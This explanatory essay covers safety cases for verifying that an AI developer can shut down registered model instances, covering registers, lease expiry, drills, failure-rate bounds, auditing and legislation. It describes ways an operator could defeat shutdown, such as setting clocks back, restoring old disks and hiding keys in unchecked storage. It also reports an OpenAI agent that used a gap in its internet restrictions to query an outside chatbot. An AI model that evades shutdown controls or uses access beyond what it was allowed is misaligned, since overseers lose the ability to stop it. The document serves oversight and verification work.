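A developer that sends its customers only encrypted weights can make a useful promise that falls short of worldwide shutdown. For example, it could promise that "all 400 registered instances at 12 customer sites stop within 90 minutes of an order and cannot restart". Leases, tests and good records could provide strong evidence that those instances will stop. The developer could not prove that nobody has extracted a readable copy of the weights, so the promise would have to state that as an assumption.

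### One claim in five parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

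Whoever writes a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For the 400 instances, the division could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Who produces it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register of copies is complete | Key-server records, compared with a count of the servers at each site | The developer and an inspector | A server that runs the model but is not on the register |
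| The order arrives | Unannounced drills, timed from the order to each licence server's first refusal | The developer's staff, with an auditor keeping the time | A licence server that still grants leases after the time allowed |
| Leases expire | Drills, and tests in which a hostile team controls the host | Customers and the test team | One instance that still answers requests after 90 minutes |
| No readable copy exists | Access logs, attestation logs, hardware tests, inspections and supplier audits | The developer, its customers and its suppliers | One readable file, or one forged attestation report that the key server accepted |
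| Restart is blocked | Attempts to start the model from old disks, old images and unregistered machines | The test team | One successful start |

The 90 minutes have to cover everything that happens after the order. With the 60-minute lease described earlier, a revoked machine can keep running for up to 63 minutes. That leaves 27 minutes for the developer to confirm that the order is genuine and change the policy on every licence server.

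### Is the register complete?

The claim covers only "registered" instances, so an unregistered copy would defeat the promise's purpose without breaking it. A developer could even improve its record by registering fewer machines. A regulator should therefore reject such a claim unless the developer can show that the register is complete.

The developer can set the key server to refuse any machine that isn't in the register. Each entry would list the machine's site, the identities of its processor and GPUs, its approved software image and its latest lease. The auditor can then compare the register with the list of machines that renewed leases. If the register has 400 entries but 403 machines renewed a lease yesterday, the developer would have to account for the three extra machines.

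OpenAI uses a similar register for its own research. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central service that gives every research job an identification number. The software that runs the model checks this number with Control Room before it produces any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models that someone is running outside the system. OpenAI can search its own network, but a developer could search a customer's network only if the customer consented to this in the contract.

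An on-site inspector can count the servers, read their serial numbers and compare both with the register. Suppliers' delivery records can reveal servers that the register omits. If a customer bought 60 eight-GPU servers and the register lists 33, the inspector should ask what the other 27 are used for. They may be running something unrelated, but the inspector would need access to them to find out.

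None of this would detect a copy that never contacted the key server. Before the weights were encrypted, they existed in readable form on the developer's training cluster, and perhaps also in a backup or on an engineer's test machine. An audit of the register therefore has to begin at the developer's premises, with a list of every person and program that has been able to read the weights since training ended.

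### Does the order arrive?

In September 2026, an OpenAI training run continued for hours even though the monitoring had worked. An agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to query an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

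Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described in August an OpenAI rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The September run seems to be the kind of case the rule was for.

A drill should begin as a real emergency would, with a message from the authority to whoever is on duty, because a drill that begins when an engineer types the stop command would miss this kind of failure. Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday. The auditor would record when the message arrived, when staff confirmed it, when someone decided to act, and when each licence server first refused a renewal. Some drills should also use a forged order, because a developer that obeys anyone who claims to be the government would let strangers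 shut down the model for 12 customers.

The promise must also specify when the 90 minutes begin. If they begin when the developer decides to act, a developer that spends three hours deciding can still keep its promise.

### What the logs can establish

Key-server records list every key released, every lease granted and every refusal. If the last lease went out at 2:10 p.m., the auditor can conclude that every approved instance should have stopped by 3:13 p.m., 63 minutes later. That conclusion depends on the lease mechanism working, because the key server does not observe the machines directly.

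An attestation log records what software started on each machine. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, notes that the strength of this evidence depends on which trusted execution environment (TEE) is used, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the manufacturer.

A log of starts does not record when anything stopped. The developer could have the approved program sign a final message just before it clears its memory, giving the time and the number of the expired lease. This message would be good evidence that the program had reached its shutdown step. Bicakci proposes similar signed, timestamped records to show which model and instructions an agency used to assess a grant application.

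A machine that has lost power sends no final message, and neither does one whose operator has disconnected it from the network and is trying to keep the model running. If 380 of the 400 instances send a final message, the developer has direct evidence for those 380 and has to rely on the leases for the other 20, which an inspector should visit first.

The developer makes the promise and also keeps most of these records, so it could alter them after a failed shutdown. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends in its training guidelines that developers keep transcripts of what agents do in tamper-proof storage, such as storage that accepts new entries but no changes. A developer could store its key-server records the same way and send a copy to the auditor as it writes them. This would prevent later changes, though not false entries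 made at the time.

### How many drills are enough?

In a drill, the developer revokes one site without warning and checks whether every instance there stops in time. Suppose that it runs n independent drills and all of them succeed. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n shutdown tests succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 / n for large n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

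Industrial engineers use similar figures for systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these systems as a precedent for AI kill switches. IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed. The range for the strictest level, SIL 4, is 0.001% to 0.01%. The table compares the other three levels with drill results, assuming one drill a month at each of the 12 sites.

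| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Range in IEC 61508 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | SIL 1: 1% to 10% | 5 months |
| 300 | 0.99% | SIL 2: 0.1% to 1% | 25 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | SIL 3: 0.01% to 0.1% | Almost 21 years |

A perfect record in 300 drills would not earn the developer a SIL 2 rating. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design, check and maintain a system, partly because testing alone finds too few software faults. The developer would replace its software image many times in 25 months, and each new image can contain a new bug. Strictly, the drill count should restart with each image that changes the lease check.

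One failure in 300 drills would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. The developer would then need roughly 470 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

The sites have an average of 33 instances each. All the instances at a site run the same image and depend on the same licence servers, so one bug could keep all of them running. For that kind of fault, a shutdown drill at one site counts as one test rather than 33.

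The promise also requires all 12 sites to stop. If each site has a 1% chance of failing to stop, and failures are independent, the chance that every site stops is 0.99^12, or about 89%. The developer could test this by revoking all 12 at once, but every customer would lose the model at the same time, and few would agree to that every month.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was, in effect, one unplanned drill with cooperative partners. A single successful drill would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%. By the 90-minute standard, this one would have counted as a failure, because access through Anthropic's own interface took more than four and a half hours to end.

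### An operator who resists

These bounds apply only to future shutdowns that resemble the drills, in which the customer's staff do not tamper with the clock, the cable or the disks. If the approved program reads the time from the host, all 300 drills would succeed, but an operator could later keep the model running indefinitely by setting the clock back.

Suppose a shutdown fails 1% of the time when the operator cooperates and every time when the operator resists. If operators resist one order in ten, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. More drills with cooperative operators would reduce only the failures that occur despite cooperation, which account for 0.9 of those 10.9 percentage points. The possibility of resistance also weakens the industrial comparison, because nobody at a refinery normally gains by preventing an emergency shutdown.

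The developer also needs adversarial tests. A hired team would receive a complete server, administrator rights over the host and several weeks to keep the model running after revocation. It would try everything an owner could, such as slowing the clock, pausing the virtual machine, restoring an old disk, starting a software image with a known flaw or presenting an unregistered machine as registered. To test whether secrets can be extracted from the hardware, the team would also need laboratory equipment and permission to open the server.

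If the team succeeds, the developer has to fix the fault and run the test again. If the team fails, that is evidence about one team with a certain budget and amount of time, and the safety case should state the budget and the time. The result can't be converted into a percentage, because attackers are not a random sample and the next team may think of something new.

Standards for such tests are still lacking. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs. Specifications for top-tier adversarial testing of AI security ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Some of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells testing and auditing services and could profit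 from these recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the work.

### Evidence that no readable copy exists

The evidence for this sub-claim is all indirect. The developer can show who had access to the readable weights and the key. Inspectors can check that nobody has broken the seals on the servers. Auditors can examine how a chipmaker guards its signing keys, how the data centre's operator vets its technicians, and whether anyone could have tampered with the software image during the build. However, these audits usually cover a sample of records on a particular date, and the supplier may have excluded the relevant attack from what it promises. For example, a clean audit of the factories that make AMD's or Intel's processors would not make the physical attacks described earlier any harder.

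This evidence also weakens with time. By the earlier formula, 12 sites, each with a 1% yearly risk of extraction, have about a 30% chance of at least one leak in three years. A claim that no readable copy exists should therefore have a date and an expiry.

A *proof of secure erasure* can provide stronger evidence about one machine. It works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier establishes how much memory and storage the machine has.
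2. It sends enough random data to fill all of it.
3. The machine stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the machine uses it to calculate a fingerprint of everything it has stored.
5. The verifier checks the fingerprint against its own calculation.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that can calculate the correct fingerprint of it has no room left for the weights. The verifier also has to isolate the machine from the network. Otherwise, the operator could send the random data to a second computer to calculate the fingerprint and leave the weights in place.

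The verifier must not overlook any storage. The B300 server described at the beginning has eight drives of 3.84 terabytes, or 30.72 terabytes in all. If the verifier knew of only seven, the eighth could hold two copies of Kimi K3. If the operator had extracted the decryption key and still had the encrypted file elsewhere, it could hide the key in 32 overlooked bytes. Filling the drives over a 10 gigabit-per-second link would take almost seven hours. The proof could therefore confirm a shutdown afterwards but could not meet a 90-minute deadline.

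Even a perfect proof that weights have been erased covers only the machine tested. An operator could copy readable weights to a portable drive before erasing them from the server, and the verifier would correctly find the server empty while the copy still existed.

Erasure can also conflict with the duty under the AI Kill Switch Act to preserve the model's weights and telemetry. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines, but it should collect customers' logs before anyone overwrites the servers that hold them.

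### What OpenAI has published

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the safety cases it thinks companies should have before they continue a large training run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The recommended measures include an alert system that can contact someone on call and pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubted that the measures would be enough but thought that full adoption would be a very large improvement.

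Control Room, announced on November 9, is closer to a shutdown mechanism. OpenAI says a job stops making progress at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay exists because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. In effect, each job has a lease of about half a minute. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system denies all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent.

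CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room and no data on how often it has stopped a job. The 35-second figure is therefore the company's own claim. It applies only to OpenAI's research systems, where the company controls every machine and no customer has a reason to interfere. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it serves to the public.

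OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A board can stop a project that its managers want to continue, but it belongs to the organisation making the promise, so a customer or a government would reasonably want an outside check.

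### Who should check?

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security verify a shutdown through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Because the list says "or", the Secretary could rely on the company's own telemetry alone. That would establish when the company's service stopped, but it would be weak evidence about a customer's machine that had stopped sending data. On-site inspectors could find an unregistered server if they had the right to enter. Forensic specialists might find a readable file on a disk, but the contents of a server's memory disappear when the power goes off.

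All four methods are used only after an order. The U.S. Congress draft does not require drills beforehand, so the first full test of a company's shutdown could be a real emergency. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days of enactment, and these could include drills. But nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws, so customers might never learn how their supplier had performed.

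California's proposals would start checks earlier. Random Length News reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. For shutdown, this could mean a new adversarial test for each software image and monthly drills. California already has part of the necessary structure. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

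The new proposals would also require more of developers than California lawmakers proposed a year earlier. According to the California State Assembly, July 2025 committee amendments to the bill that became SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. A developer could have complied by answering no. The 2026 recommendations would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down such a model.

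An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to report a failed drill. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. The governor's advisers recommend that the state license auditors and be able to revoke their licenses. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

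I think it is better for the state to assign the auditor for shutdown, because the auditor has to do things the developer would rather avoid, such as calling a drill on a holiday. Industry could still help write the tests. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, but a body those companies run should not also decide whether they have passed.

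Even a licensed auditor would need the customers' cooperation, because California cannot give anyone the right to enter a server room in Japan. The developer would have to write inspections and unannounced drills into each contract, and stop renewing leases for customers that refuse them.

### Three ways to word the promise

A weak promise might read, "We will make reasonable efforts to stop our model in an emergency." A developer can easily keep this promise because it specifies no machines, deadline or result.

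A defensible promise is longer:

> "When we receive an order from the named authority, all 400 instances on our register will stop within 90 minutes, and we will release no key that would let them restart. This assumes that the hardware has kept the key and the weights secret. An independent auditor has compared the register with the servers at all 12 sites. It has observed 300 unannounced site drills without a failure, and its test team tried for 12 weeks to defeat the lease without success. We do not promise to stop a copy that someone has extracted. This statement expires in six months, or earlier if we change the lease software or a site refuses an inspection."

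Each sentence in the statement gives outsiders something to check or identifies one of the developer's assumptions. The figures are invented, and a developer could use the statement only after doing the work it describes. If researchers published a new attack on the processors at these sites, the developer would have to withdraw the statement until it had dealt with the attack, even if every drill had succeeded.

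A developer could not support a promise such as "We can shut down every copy of our model, anywhere, at any time." To justify it, the developer would need evidence about every drive and server in the world, including hidden ones.
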